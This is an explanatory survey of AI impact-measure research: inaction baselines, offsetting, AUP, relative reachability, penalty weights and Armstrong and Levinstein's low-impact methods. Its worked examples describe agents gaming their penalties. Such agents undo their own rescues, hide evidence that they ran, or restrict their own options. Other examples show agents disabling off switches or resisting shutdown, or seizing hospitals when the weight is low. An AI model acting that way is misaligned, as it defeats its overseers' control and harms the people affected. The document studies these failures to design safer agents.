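In an early forum post, Turner called this problem *clinginess*. A clingy agent avoids causing certain effects and also stops other people from causing them. In one of his examples, an agent pushes a vase to the left, and a person then decides to break it. If the person could not have reached the vase in its original position, the vase stays whole in the inaction baseline, and the agent is held responsible for the person's decision.

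He first considered a comparison in which the agent does nothing but the person behaves as if the agent had acted. This works if the person changes their mind after seeing the agent. It fails in the vase example because, in the comparison, the person tries to break a vase that is still out of reach. No vase breaks there, so the agent is again responsible for the one that breaks in reality.

At each step, Turner's next version identified the effects that would follow only if the agent went ahead, and then counted only those that actually happened. The second condition matters because stopping halfway through a plan can cause harm that the rest of the plan would have prevented. If an agent pushes a vase off a table and then catches it, the vase doesn't break, although it would have if the agent had stopped after the push.

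This version no longer penalised the agent for other people's choices, but it let the agent avoid the penalty by threatening or manipulating people into doing the damage, since they would then count as the cause. Turner concluded that there might be an unavoidable trade-off. If the agent is responsible for everything that follows from its actions, it has a reason to restrict people's freedom, but if it isn't responsible for what people do, the penalty works only if the agent can't corrupt them. He could not find a way to distinguish coercion from ordinary influence without making value judgements.

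The stepwise inaction baseline removes much of the clinginess. Once the sushi is on the table, the person will eat it if the robot does nothing, so the robot gains nothing by intervening. However, to count delayed effects, designers often add an inaction rollout, a simulated future in which the agent does nothing from a given state on. The penalty for putting the dish down then includes the expected meal. Turner worried that this could lead an agent to restrict people's reactions in advance, for example by delivering the sushi in a locked box.

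### The car on a winding road

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting on LessWrong as Vika, 2020) reported that researchers then considered stepwise inaction the best baseline. It gives the agent no reason to interfere with its environment or to undo its own progress on the task. But it assumes that the agent can stop at any moment without making things worse, which isn't true of many tasks.

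If a self-driving car does nothing as it enters a bend, for example, it leaves the road and crashes, so the baseline is a crash. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that such a car would get no penalty for spilling coffee over its seats, since a crash would do at least as much damage.

Suppose the environment has 100 states, all reachable while the car stays on the road. After a crash, only five are reachable, and none of them has a clean seat. Spilling the coffee makes the 50 states with a clean seat unreachable. If the baseline is the wreck, relative reachability gives the spill a penalty of zero, because all five states reachable from the wreck are still reachable after the spill. If the baseline were a clean car parked in a garage, the penalty would be 0.5, because the spill loses 50 of the 100 states.

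AUP has a different problem, because it also penalises increases in ability. Suppose the Q-values for the auxiliary goals add up to 20 if the car takes the bend normally, 18 if it takes the bend but spills the coffee, and 1 if it crashes, and that every goal does worst after the crash. The no-op leads to the crash, so steering normally changes the total by 19. Dividing by the no-op total of 1 gives a scaled penalty of 19, which at a weight of 0.5 takes 9.5 points from the car's score. If the car also spills the coffee, the change is 17 and it loses only 8.5 points. Spilling the coffee therefore improves its score by one point, because it leaves the car's abilities slightly closer to what they would be after the crash.

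The long-run inaction baseline includes a crash only if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. If the car starts in a garage, it stays there in the baseline. But the stepwise baseline includes a crash at every bend. Naiff and Goel note that the same problem arises in any task where a sudden interruption is harmful, which would include surgery.

One solution is to replace the no-op with a better default. For driving, Krakovna and colleagues suggested a fail-safe policy that smoothly follows the road, but designers would need a different policy for each kind of task. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy that captures what should normally happen and using it as the stepwise default. The penalty would then depend on how well designers had trained this second policy.

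Another commenter asked if the penalty should depend on whether the baseline is good or bad. Krakovna answered that the baseline represents what happens by default, so that the agent is not penalised for things it did not cause. Specifying what ought to happen would usually require human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. This answer is reasonable when a person would have fallen ill anyway, but it doesn't help in the car example, where the default is bad only because the agent is already driving.

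Turner also liked the idea of comparing each action with the current state. A car now on the road would then count a crash as a large change. But a running agent that could avoid being switched off would also count its own shutdown as a large change, so it would have a strong reason to resist.

### Preserving the ability to do future tasks

In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried to give a better justification for the no-interference requirement. They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. On this view, a broken vase is a problem because someone may later ask for flowers in it, and it would not matter if nobody ever used the room again.

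The method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete an unknown future task:

$$\text{auxiliary reward} = \beta\, D \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i}\right]$$

Here each future task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state, and $F(i)$ is the probability of that task. In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the goal. $N_i$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal of task $i$ from its current state, so the last term is the goal's discounted reachability. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter, and $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before then.

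On its own, this reward encourages interference. The paper illustrates this with a two-state environment, whose states could stand for an uneaten and an eaten dish of sushi. By default, the first state changes irreversibly into the second, but the agent can prevent the change. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is 1 and the two future tasks are equally likely. After the first step, the agent earns a total of 0.45 if it lets a person eat the sushi and 0.855 if it keeps the dish uneaten. Letting the person eat would earn at least as much only if the task involving the empty dish were at least ten times as likely as the other.

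To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues introduced a *baseline policy*, which represents what happens by default, such as always taking the no-op. The method works as follows:

1. After $T$ steps of the current task, simulate the baseline policy for $T$ steps from the starting state to find the baseline state.
2. Choose a possible future task at random.
3. Imagine the agent attempting it from the current state while a second agent, the *reference agent*, attempts it from the baseline state.
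4. If one arrives first, it waits for the other. The agent gets the reward only when both have reached the goal.

The value of future task $i$ is now the expected value of $\gamma^{\max(N_i, N'_i)}$, where $N'_i$ is the number of steps the reference agent needs. If the person eats the sushi by default, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it. The agent gets nothing for such tasks whether it saves the dish or not. In the two-state example, the order is reversed:

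| Reward after the first step | Let the person eat | Keep the dish uneaten |
|---|---|---|
| Without a reference agent | 0.45 | 0.855 |
| With a reference agent | 0.45 | 0.405 |

The agent that keeps the dish now does slightly worse, because it is one step further from the only goal that still counts.

Krakovna and colleagues also formally defined an interference incentive. The definition sets the reward for the current task to zero, so that the agent has no legitimate reason to do anything. If some policy then earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy, the auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive. They proved that their method never creates one in a deterministic environment, meaning one without chance events. The larger of $N_i$ and $N'_i$ is never less than $N'_i$, so no policy can earn more on any future task than an agent that followed the baseline.

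In deterministic environments, the method produces the same incentives as relative reachability with the long-run inaction baseline. The 2020 paper therefore mainly contributes the justification and the definition. Krakovna said on AXRP that relative reachability had at first seemed somewhat ad hoc, and that it was reassuring to arrive at nearly the same measure from a different starting point.

The definition doesn't cover clinginess, because with the task reward set to zero, the robot never delivers the sushi and nobody reacts to the delivery. A robot that is rewarded for delivering the sushi can still gain by keeping it from the person afterwards, because in the reference agent's world the sushi stays uneaten in the kitchen. The proof rules out interference only for an agent with no task, so it doesn't apply to the agents people want to use, which all have tasks.

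Chance events also cause problems. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The vase survives in 90% of the simulated baselines, so the reference agent can usually complete tasks that need it. When the person comes in, the agent can keep most of its reward for those tasks by stopping the person. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the outcome with what would have happened on that occasion if the agent had done nothing. In a simulation, they could do this by fixing the random seed, the number that determines every chance event, but they did not know how to do it in the real world. The 2017 proposal handles this case better if the AI compares probabilities before it starts. If the AI plans to leave the person alone, the vase has a 10% chance of breaking whether the AI is on or off, but a plan to intervene changes that chance.

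The method also needs a baseline policy, and Krakovna and colleagues left open how to choose one. They noted that switching the agent off is hard to express as a policy in an environment without a no-op. They recommended running the baseline policy from the start rather than stepwise, because the stepwise version can miss delayed side effects.

Each baseline avoids some of these faults and has others:

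| Baseline | Encourages interference | Penalises people's reactions to the agent | Misses harm on the winding road | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switched on | No | Yes, including reactions to the AI's existence if people know about it | No, if the car would have stayed parked | How the world would go without the AI |
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | No, if the car started out parked | The first state |
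| Inaction | Not in deterministic environments | Yes | Only if the agent starts in a moving car | The result of doing nothing since the start |
| Stepwise inaction | No | Only reactions it foresees when it acts | Yes, at every bend | The result of one no-op, or of a longer rollout for delayed effects |

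## Offsetting and delayed effects

Besides interfering, an agent can lower its penalty by *offsetting*, which means cancelling an effect it has already had. Sometimes it cancels the effect its designers asked for.

### Saving a vase and putting it back

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows this in a small environment. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its far end, where the vase will break. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should move the vase to the floor and then stay put.

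In the inaction baseline the agent never moves, so the vase breaks. Suppose the agent loses 2 points for each step the vase is still whole, and 18 steps remain after the rescue. If the agent leaves the vase on the floor, its total is 50 − 18 × 2 = 14. If it puts the vase back and loses points for only two of those steps, its total is 50 − 2 × 2 = 46.

Changing the penalty weight does not help. With a penalty of $c$ points per step, keeping the vase safe earns $50 - 18c$ and putting it back earns $50 - 2c$, which is more for any $c$ above zero. Once the agent has its 50 points, only the penalty can still influence it. If $c$ is above 25, the agent does not rescue the vase.

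Turner and colleagues describe the same fault in a robot that rescues items thrown away by mistake. It might save a vase, collect the reward and then dispose of the vase anyway. They introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. At the moment of the rescue, the agent pays for the difference between a vase on the floor and a vase still on the belt. At the next step the baseline starts from a world in which the vase is already on the floor, so leaving it there costs nothing. If the rescue costs 2 points and putting the vase back costs another 2, the totals are:

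| Plan | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Save the vase and leave it safe | 50 − 36 = 14 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Save the vase and put it back | 50 − 4 = 46 | 50 − 2 − 2 = 46 |
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |

Putting the vase back used to gain the agent 32 points and now loses it 2.

Relative reachability without discounting, a deviation measure that counts only losses, avoids the problem even with the inaction baseline. Suppose the environment has 20 states, ten with a whole vase and ten with a broken one. In the baseline, once the vase breaks, the agent can reach only the ten broken-vase states. An agent that saved the vase can also reach those ten, because it could still put the vase back. It has lost nothing, so its penalty is zero and it has nothing to offset.

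If the measure also counts gains, the ten whole-vase states that only the rescuer can reach produce a penalty of 10/20 = 0.5. Discounting also brings back a penalty, because the rescuer needs extra steps to break the vase. If a broken-vase state is five steps away instead of two, its reachability at a discount factor of 0.99 falls from 0.980 to 0.951. If all ten broken-vase states lose that much, the average loss across all twenty states is only 0.015, but any penalty above zero makes offsetting worthwhile.

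The undiscounted measure ignores reversible effects, so Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a penalty meant to cover those effects too must use the stepwise baseline.

### The cured patient

Under the 2017 proposal, the AI evaluates a whole plan at once instead of paying a penalty at each step. A lasting difference still raises $R$, so the AI has a reason to plan a way to remove the difference once the task is done. This is an inference from the formulas.

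Suppose an AI has to cure a patient. Its utility $u$ is 1 if a test at the end of the year finds no cancer, and the penalty weight $\mu$ is 1. One of the variables in $R$ is whether the patient is alive ten years later. The chance of this is 10% without the AI and 80% after the cure. If the designers compare variables one at a time, $R$ is 0.7 and the AI scores 0.3. If the AI also lowers the patient's chance of survival back to 10% after the test, this variable shows no difference and the score rises to almost 1.

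The result depends on when $u$ measures success. If $u$ were 1 only for a patient still alive after ten years, cancelling the cure would lower the expected value of $u$ by 0.7 and the penalty by $0.7\mu$. The agent would then gain from offsetting only if $\mu$ were above 1.

Arbital describes this danger for any penalty that compares the AI's actions with doing nothing. Its example is an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual death statistics unchanged. Curing everyone would affect many of the variables that Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind, such as stock prices or the air pressure in Dhaka, while curing one patient would hardly affect them. The incentive to cancel a benefit therefore grows with its size.

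Armstrong and Levinstein's undetectability rule gives the AI a reason to conceal its work. If a patient has a 1% chance of surviving without the AI and a 99% chance with it, the patient's survival is strong evidence that the AI ran. The AI can lower its penalty by getting rid of that evidence.

Relative reachability without discounting would not penalise the cure, because the agent could still bring about the patient's death. None of the 2017 rules can avoid the penalty this way, because they compare what will happen rather than what the agent could do.

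### Harm that arrives later

The stepwise baseline restarts at every step, so a penalty based on it can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a safe vase on the belt, undiscounted relative reachability registers no loss at that step, because the agent could still take the vase off. The agent then does nothing, as in the baseline, so the vase breaks in both cases and there is no penalty at any later step either.

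In her 2020 post on baselines, Krakovna gave the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground, its breaking is the default outcome. A measure of abilities would detect much of this effect when the agent drops the vase, provided the agent cannot catch it. The belt case is harder because the agent keeps the ability to prevent the harm but doesn't use it.

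Turner and colleagues found the same weakness in AUP. Suppose an agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within its first two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step it stays on. At a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately gives a Q-value of 250. The no-op gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, but it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down.

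They addressed this by comparing two inaction rollouts. In one, the agent takes the action it is considering and then does nothing, and in the other it does nothing throughout. In the off-switch example, the first rollout ends with the agent running and the second with it shut down, so the difference is large. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues ran the rollouts to the ninth time step and compared the Q-values there.

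A comparison at a single step misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared the rollouts at every step, using what they call the rollout value:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\!\left(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\right)$$

Here $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops from $s_t$, and $V_x$ is the agent's ability to reach state $x$ from there (or, for AUP, to pursue goal $x$). The rollout value averages that ability over the simulated future, giving later steps less weight. The penalty compares the rollout value of the current state with that of the baseline state.

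Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. Half of all states require a whole vase, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and travel time doesn't matter. For each of those states, $V_x$ is 1 for the first two terms and 0 afterwards, so the rollout value is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, compared with 1 if the agent had left the vase alone. The loss is 0.81 for each of those states and averages 0.405 over all states. If the vase took ten steps to break, the average would be 0.174.

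Rollouts can bring offsetting back in a different form. Naiff and Goel point out that a rollout works like an inaction baseline that starts now and lasts for the length of the rollout. So the agent has a reason to offset within that window, and the penalty misses delayed effects that occur after it ends.

A second belt shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent earns its reward as soon as the vase leaves the first belt, and it can put the vase either on the floor or on a slower belt that ends at the same drop. If the rollouts are long enough, the baseline vase is broken by the final step. A vase on the floor is still whole, so the agent is penalized for putting it there. A vase on the slower belt also breaks, so the final states barely differ and the agent prefers that belt. Restarting the baseline after the rescue doesn't prevent this offsetting, because the rescue itself ensures that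 the vase will break.

Naiff and Goel thought a window of limited length might still be a good compromise. Reversing changes made long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that rely on them.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object to the assumption that the agent will do nothing after its current action. If an agent jumps, for example, the rollout does not let it prepare to land, so the penalty covers a fall that the agent never intended. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead. As Krakovna noted in the comments on her post, this requires a complete model of the world, while an inaction rollout only requires predicting the result of the no-op in each state.

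Chaos is another difficulty. In an environment very sensitive to small disturbances, even an ordinary movement will eventually lead to a different state than inaction would have. Lindner and colleagues expect a penalty in such an environment to fall on everything the agent does. The agent would then either do nothing or, if the penalty were given less weight, cause side effects that the penalty can't distinguish from chaotic noise.

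They thought Armstrong and Levinstein's 2017 paper offered a solution in its close election example, which compares probabilities instead of single outcomes. They knew of no method that had implemented this.

### Cleaning up and undoing the task

In the post, Krakovna argues that rollouts leave a more basic problem unsolved, because they penalise the agent when it sets a delayed effect in motion but give it no reason to prevent the effect afterwards.

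In her main example, an agent has to drive along a straight road from point A to point B. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving if the agent does nothing. Further along there is a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. If the agent does nothing, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian.

Suppose reaching B earns 50 points and the collision carries a penalty of 30. When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts the collision, and the agent immediately loses 30 points. By the time it reaches the light, the collision has become the default outcome, so driving on adds no further penalty and the agent finishes with 20. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, braking is a large departure from the default and might add another 30-point penalty, which leaves the agent with −10. Braking adds no penalty under a measure that counts only losses, but it doesn't recover the 30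 points.

The long-run inaction baseline handles this case correctly. In that baseline the car never leaves A and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent is penalized for the collision only if it happens. Braking offsets the agent's earlier acceleration, which is what the designers want here.

In her other example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and strangers may walk in if it leaves the door open. In Lindner and colleagues' version, the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. With stepwise inaction and a rollout, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door.

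Krakovna distinguished these cases from the vase on the belt by asking whether the effect is part of the task. The agent's task is to save the vase, so it should not undo the rescue. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should close it afterward. The stepwise baseline discourages both kinds of offsetting, and the long-run inaction baseline encourages both.

In the comments, Armstrong thought the pedestrian example showed a need for more information about what things mean to people, since a pedestrian's death is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should give the pedestrian more weight because hitting a person removes more options. She later agreed that impact measures probably couldn't do entirely without such information. Turner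 agreed for ordinary side effects. AUP would not penalize a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, because that doesn't affect what the agent can do.

Krakovna proposed using the long-run inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, instead of only once on completion, so that it has a reason to preserve the task's results. She argued that designers can't list everything an agent should avoid, but they can reasonably be expected to say what it should achieve. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues make the same argument for starting the baseline policy at the beginning of the task.

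In the vase environment, Krakovna suggested a reward of 1 for each state with a whole vase. If the penalty were 2 points per step, that reward would be too small, because the agent would lose a net 1 point for every step after the rescue and would do better to leave the vase on the belt. With a reward of 5 and the same penalty, the agent would gain a net 3 points per step, so keeping the vase safe for 18 steps would earn 54, while putting it back after two would earn 6.

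If such a reward isn't feasible, she suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the rescue, the baseline would start from a world with the vase on the floor, so the agent would not be penalized for leaving it there. The agent on its way to the store would earn its reward only on arrival, so it would still have a reason to close the door. This works only if rewards are rare and given for real results. If the agent also earned small rewards for progress, each one would restart the baseline from a world that included the agent's latest side effects. The method also needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the task, to catch effects that have not yet occurred.

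A practical disadvantage of the long-run baseline is that the agent has to know how many steps have passed, whereas the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state. One of Krakovna's solutions is to calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing simulations of the agent's whole policy and of inaction. The 2017 proposal has a similar structure.

Lindner and colleagues agreed that some offsetting is desirable and explained why the undesirable kind is hard to prevent. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is done, such as the vase leaving the belt, when they actually care about a consequence, such as the vase staying whole. A real task has too many consequences for anyone to reward each one, so most go unrewarded and the penalty gives them negative value.

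They had three objections to rewarding every state in which the task is done:

- Those states can have harmful side effects of their own. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore the harm.
- Many tasks have no moment of completion, and the agent collects rewards throughout.
- An agent that goes on earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. In the vase example, it would lose 3 points for every step it was off.

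They concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem and that the field needed a new baseline. For tasks with a clear goal state, they suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which. The agent would have to leave alone whatever the goal state causes, but could offset the other effects of its actions. It could close the front door, for example, because reaching the store does not cause the door to be open. They left open how to extend this to tasks without a goal state.

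Any rule that protects a task's consequences would stop the AI from interfering with the replication of Arbital's self-replicating pink paint, since the replication is one of those consequences. Arbital also considers protecting only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Almost any pink paint will make people notice the colour, but very few paints will replicate. This test fails for an AI that has to shut down a nuclear plant, because people would want it to prevent the release of radioactivity even if most ways of shutting the plant down released some.

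Knowing that an effect is not part of the task is also not enough to determine whether it is harmful. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a reaction that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger mass of oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

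### Giving up abilities to lower the penalty

In a comment on Krakovna's post, Armstrong argued that the stepwise inaction penalty is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that the agent's current preferences differ from its later ones. A time-inconsistent agent may spend resources to restrict its own future choices, and others can exploit it by charging it for changing its mind.

His example is a robot that earns a reward $r$ for reaching a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of $p$ for reaching a red button, which the robot does not plan to press. The robot starts seven squares from the red button, and its shortest route to the blue one passes within three squares of it. AUP penalises the robot as the red button becomes easier to reach and again as it becomes harder to reach, so the undiscounted penalties for the route add up to $2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$.

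Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next $n$ turns, where $n > 30$. The red button lies to the south, so the robot would have to wait for the block to end and then walk three squares to reach it. The robot incurs a single penalty of $p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{n+3})$ for the block. After that it can walk straight to the blue button, because its movements no longer affect how soon it could press the red one.

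With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.8, $p = 1$, $r = 5$ and $n = 31$, the reward for reaching the blue button in eight steps is worth 0.84. The ordinary walk incurs a penalty of 0.60, which leaves 0.23, while blocking incurs a penalty of 0.21, which leaves 0.63. But at Turner and colleagues' default discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is only 0.03 for the walk and 0.10 for the same block, so blocking could beat walking only if the block were much shorter.

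The robot never had the goal of going south to the red button. It restricts itself only to change what it *could* have done, because that is what the penalty measures.

Armstrong's argument also applies to the starting-state and long-run inaction baselines. With either one, the comparison robot stays seven squares from the red button, and the real robot is penalized whenever it could reach the button in more or fewer than seven turns. It can lower its penalty by making sure it can't reach the button in fewer than seven.

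He then traced the problem to the deviation measure. AUP measures how well the agent could do with the best possible actions, so the result depends on which actions are available. A penalty that depends only on the state of the world and the baseline is an ordinary reward function, and gives the agent no reason to restrict itself. By this reasoning, relative reachability should have the same fault as AUP, but a penalty on variables such as the harvest or air pressure, as in the first of the 2017 rules, should not.

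One reader replied that AUP's reward depends only on the current state and action, which normally makes an agent consistent. The inconsistency appears because Armstrong treats the block as outside the environment. If the environment's state includes whether the robot has blocked itself, the reward depends on that fact, although designers wouldn't want it to. Armstrong similarly noted that instead of removing "go south" from the robot's list of actions, one can describe a state in which going south does nothing. The robot is then formally consistent, but it still puts itself into that state.

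Another reader thought some self-restriction might be useful. An agent could accept an increase in specialised abilities instead of a general increase in power, which designers would often prefer.

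## The weight of the penalty and the room left for useful work

Doing nothing usually gives an agent the lowest penalty, so with a high enough penalty weight the agent will do nothing. Designers need a lower weight, at which the agent works on its task but still avoids serious side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that designers could find such a weight safely, and thought that in many cases it might not exist.

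### Lowering the weight until the AI acts

Designers could start with a very large $\mu$, so that the AI stays idle, and then reduce it in steps until the AI does something that increases $u$. Armstrong and Levinstein objected that designers know so little about the right value of $\mu$ that they can't choose the size of the steps either. The AI might stay idle for a million steps, and the next step might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous.

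Suppose an AI has to treat a disease and can choose from three plans. The useful one is to recommend a better drug, and the dangerous one is to seize control of every hospital.

| Plan | Task score $u$ | Impact $R$ | $R$ if any visible action adds 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend a drug | 0.6 | 2 | 14 |
| Seize the hospitals | 1 | 10 | 22 |

With the impacts in the third column, the AI does nothing when $\mu$ is above 0.3, recommends the drug when it is between 0.05 and 0.3, and seizes the hospitals when it is below 0.05. Designers who start at 0.8 and halve the weight each time will reach the useful range at 0.2. Dividing by ten could take them from 0.4 to 0.04, past the useful range, and they would find out only when the AI started to seize the hospitals.

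Smaller steps can't help if there is no useful range, which Armstrong and Levinstein considered the central failure. This can happen because people learn from even a useful result that the AI has run, and their reactions count towards its impact. The last column adds the same amount to both active plans for these reactions. The AI now does nothing until $\mu$ falls to about 0.045, and below that it seizes the hospitals, so no weight makes it recommend the drug.

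Under the formula, a useful plan can score highest at some penalty weight only if it has more task score per unit of impact than any more drastic plan. In the third column, the drug scores 0.3 per unit and the seizure 0.1, but once both plans attract attention, the figures fall to 0.043 and 0.045. Adding the same fixed impact to any plan that involves acting therefore favours drastic plans.

A weight that works today may also stop working when the AI becomes more capable. Suppose the designers settle on 0.2, and the AI later finds a way to take over the hospitals with an unweighted penalty of only 3. This plan scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is higher than the 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for recommending the drug.

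### The same choice in relative reachability and AUP

Krakovna and colleagues rely on the penalty weight $\beta$ to keep the agent from breaking the vase while still letting it make the omelette. They could search a grid of values for $\beta$ in their experiments because a failed run in a simulation harms nobody.

A value of $\beta$ that suits one environment may not suit another. In the 2019 version, the penalty is an average over all states. If an accident puts five states out of reach, the penalty is 0.5 in an environment with ten states and 0.005 in one with a thousand. The designers would need to make $\beta$ a hundred times as large to discourage the same accident as strongly in the larger environment.

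AUP divides its penalty by SCALE, which gives designers a fixed reference point for choosing $\lambda$. Turner and colleagues found that when $\lambda$ was above 1, their agent never finished its task. In most of their environments, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, which also ended the episode. The agent could then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty was exactly 1, the same as for an agent that shuts itself down. Reaching the goal was therefore worth $1 - \lambda$, which is 0.33 at their default weight of 0.67 and −0.2 at a weight of 1.2.

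This limit depends on the size of the task reward, but not on the environment or on which random goals the designers use. Turner and colleagues proved that multiplying both the task reward and $\lambda$ by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged, so with a reward of 10 the limit would be 10.

Small values of $\lambda$ led to side effects. In an environment where the agent has to push a crate out of its way, it pushed the crate into a corner for good. Turner and colleagues suggested that designers could "seemingly" lower $\lambda$ until the agent became effective, which would reduce the risk of deploying an agent that was not cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned against this procedure. It looks safer here because designers know the value of $\lambda$ below which the agent stops being idle, and because a small gridworld offers few plans. But designers cannot tell from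 either advantage how far below that value the dangerous range begins.

One variant of attainable utility preservation (AUP) had no penalty weight $\lambda$ that worked in every environment. This agent compared actions only one step ahead, and it left its off switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1. With $\lambda$ that high, it would never have reached the goal in the other environments.

Turner and colleagues loosely interpret $\lambda$ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be specified, which gives a reason to raise or lower $\lambda$ but doesn't determine its value. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati instead adjust an AUP-style weight during use to keep the rate of undesirable outcomes close to a target the user sets.

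Lowering a weight slowly also takes time. Turner raised this himself in April 2019, in a LessWrong discussion he opened called *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. He expected competition to push people to cut corners on safety. If many groups could build a powerful AI and none knew how to align it, the first to set the weight too low or remove the penalty could cause a disaster for everyone.

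### Exempting the message

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to limit only the AI's negative impact. They thought designers could not list the bad effects in advance but could describe the good effect they wanted. They therefore looked for ways to exempt that effect from the penalty instead of lowering the penalty on everything.

The simplest is to exempt the AI's output. Suppose the AI sends a message $O$. The designers also install a device that sends a random message if the AI stays off, so that there is some chance, however small, of the same message without the AI. Both sides of the comparison then take the message as given:

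$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O) \right|$$

If the message names a drug that turns out to cure a disease, the cure adds nothing to the penalty, because people would also have tested the drug and found the cure if the random device had happened to name it. If the AI also copies itself onto other computers, the penalty still covers the copying, which happens only in the world where the AI ran. The same change works for the undetectability rule, where the imaginary investigator already knows the message and looks for further evidence of the AI.

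This blocks every route to influence except the message, which is unprotected. If the message contains plans for a machine that will kill its builders, people might build the machine wherever the plans came from. The deaths would then occur in both worlds too, so Armstrong and Levinstein called the message an unsafe output channel. In *High impact from low impact*, Armstrong had written that such a special channel felt like cheating.

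### Conditioning on an announcement of success

Without that exemption, a coherent message is strong evidence that the AI ran. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested adding a substitute to the box that could produce a coherent message if the AI stayed off. The substitute could be a person, a simulated human brain, a chatbot or a random selection of messages from the internet. But the penalty then gives the AI a reason to imitate the substitute perfectly and do nothing more.

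The designers can get better answers than the substitute's by making the comparison depend on a later event. Suppose they want stock market advice and will announce that it was good if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. Call this announcement $A$. The penalty compares the world in which the AI advised them and $A$ followed with the world in which the substitute advised them and $A$ followed. Both worlds include the designers' new wealth, so the AI can produce it without a penalty.

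Armstrong and Levinstein wanted $A$ to have a reasonable chance of happening without the AI. In their example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random choice replaces its recommendation. $A$ is the announcement that the chosen stock did better than all the others, so its probability without the AI is 1/1000. If the AI can pick the winner 60% of the time, it makes success 600 times as likely, and the penalty does not count that increase. They described the AI as a "probability pump" because it gives the best of the advice that a random choice could have given.

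Sabotaging the other 999 companies to guarantee the win would produce a large difference, because those companies are usually in ordinary condition when a random choice happens to win. Faking the announcement would also produce a large difference. An AI told simply to make $A$ happen might force the designers to say the words, but in the world without the AI nothing would force them, so the announcement is a fairly reliable sign of success. Armstrong and Levinstein could therefore use the announcement, which is easy to define, instead of having to define "getting rich".

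This method fails when success without the AI is too unlikely. Suppose a random message has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a cure for a disease, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading people to announce a cure by mistake. In 99.9% of the worlds where the AI is off and the announcement comes, there is no cure. The AI would therefore lower its penalty by producing a mistaken announcement too. The method can make a plausible success much more likely, but it works poorly for results that nobody could have found by luck. It also exempts from the penalty any harm that normally follows the announced success.

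### Two coordinates for a laser

The third method splits a task between two AIs. In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people have a laser that could deflect it if they knew where to aim. A single low-impact AI would not help them aim, because saving the planet would have an enormous impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein use two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. Alice's utility depends only on the worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser lacks a correct y-coordinate and misses, so supplying the correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing, and Alice supplies it. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Since both are almost certainly on, the laser hits the asteroid. Each AI still has a reason not to escape or hide something dangerous in its answer, because either act would have a large impact even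 with the other AI off.

A reader of the original post doubted that the impact would be small enough, since people might get the right y-coordinate another way. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that they will. Her correct answer then raises the Earth's chance of survival by one percentage point, so $R$ is 0.01 if survival is one of the variables and the designers compare variables separately. If a correct answer is worth 1 to her, she will supply it at any penalty weight below 100.

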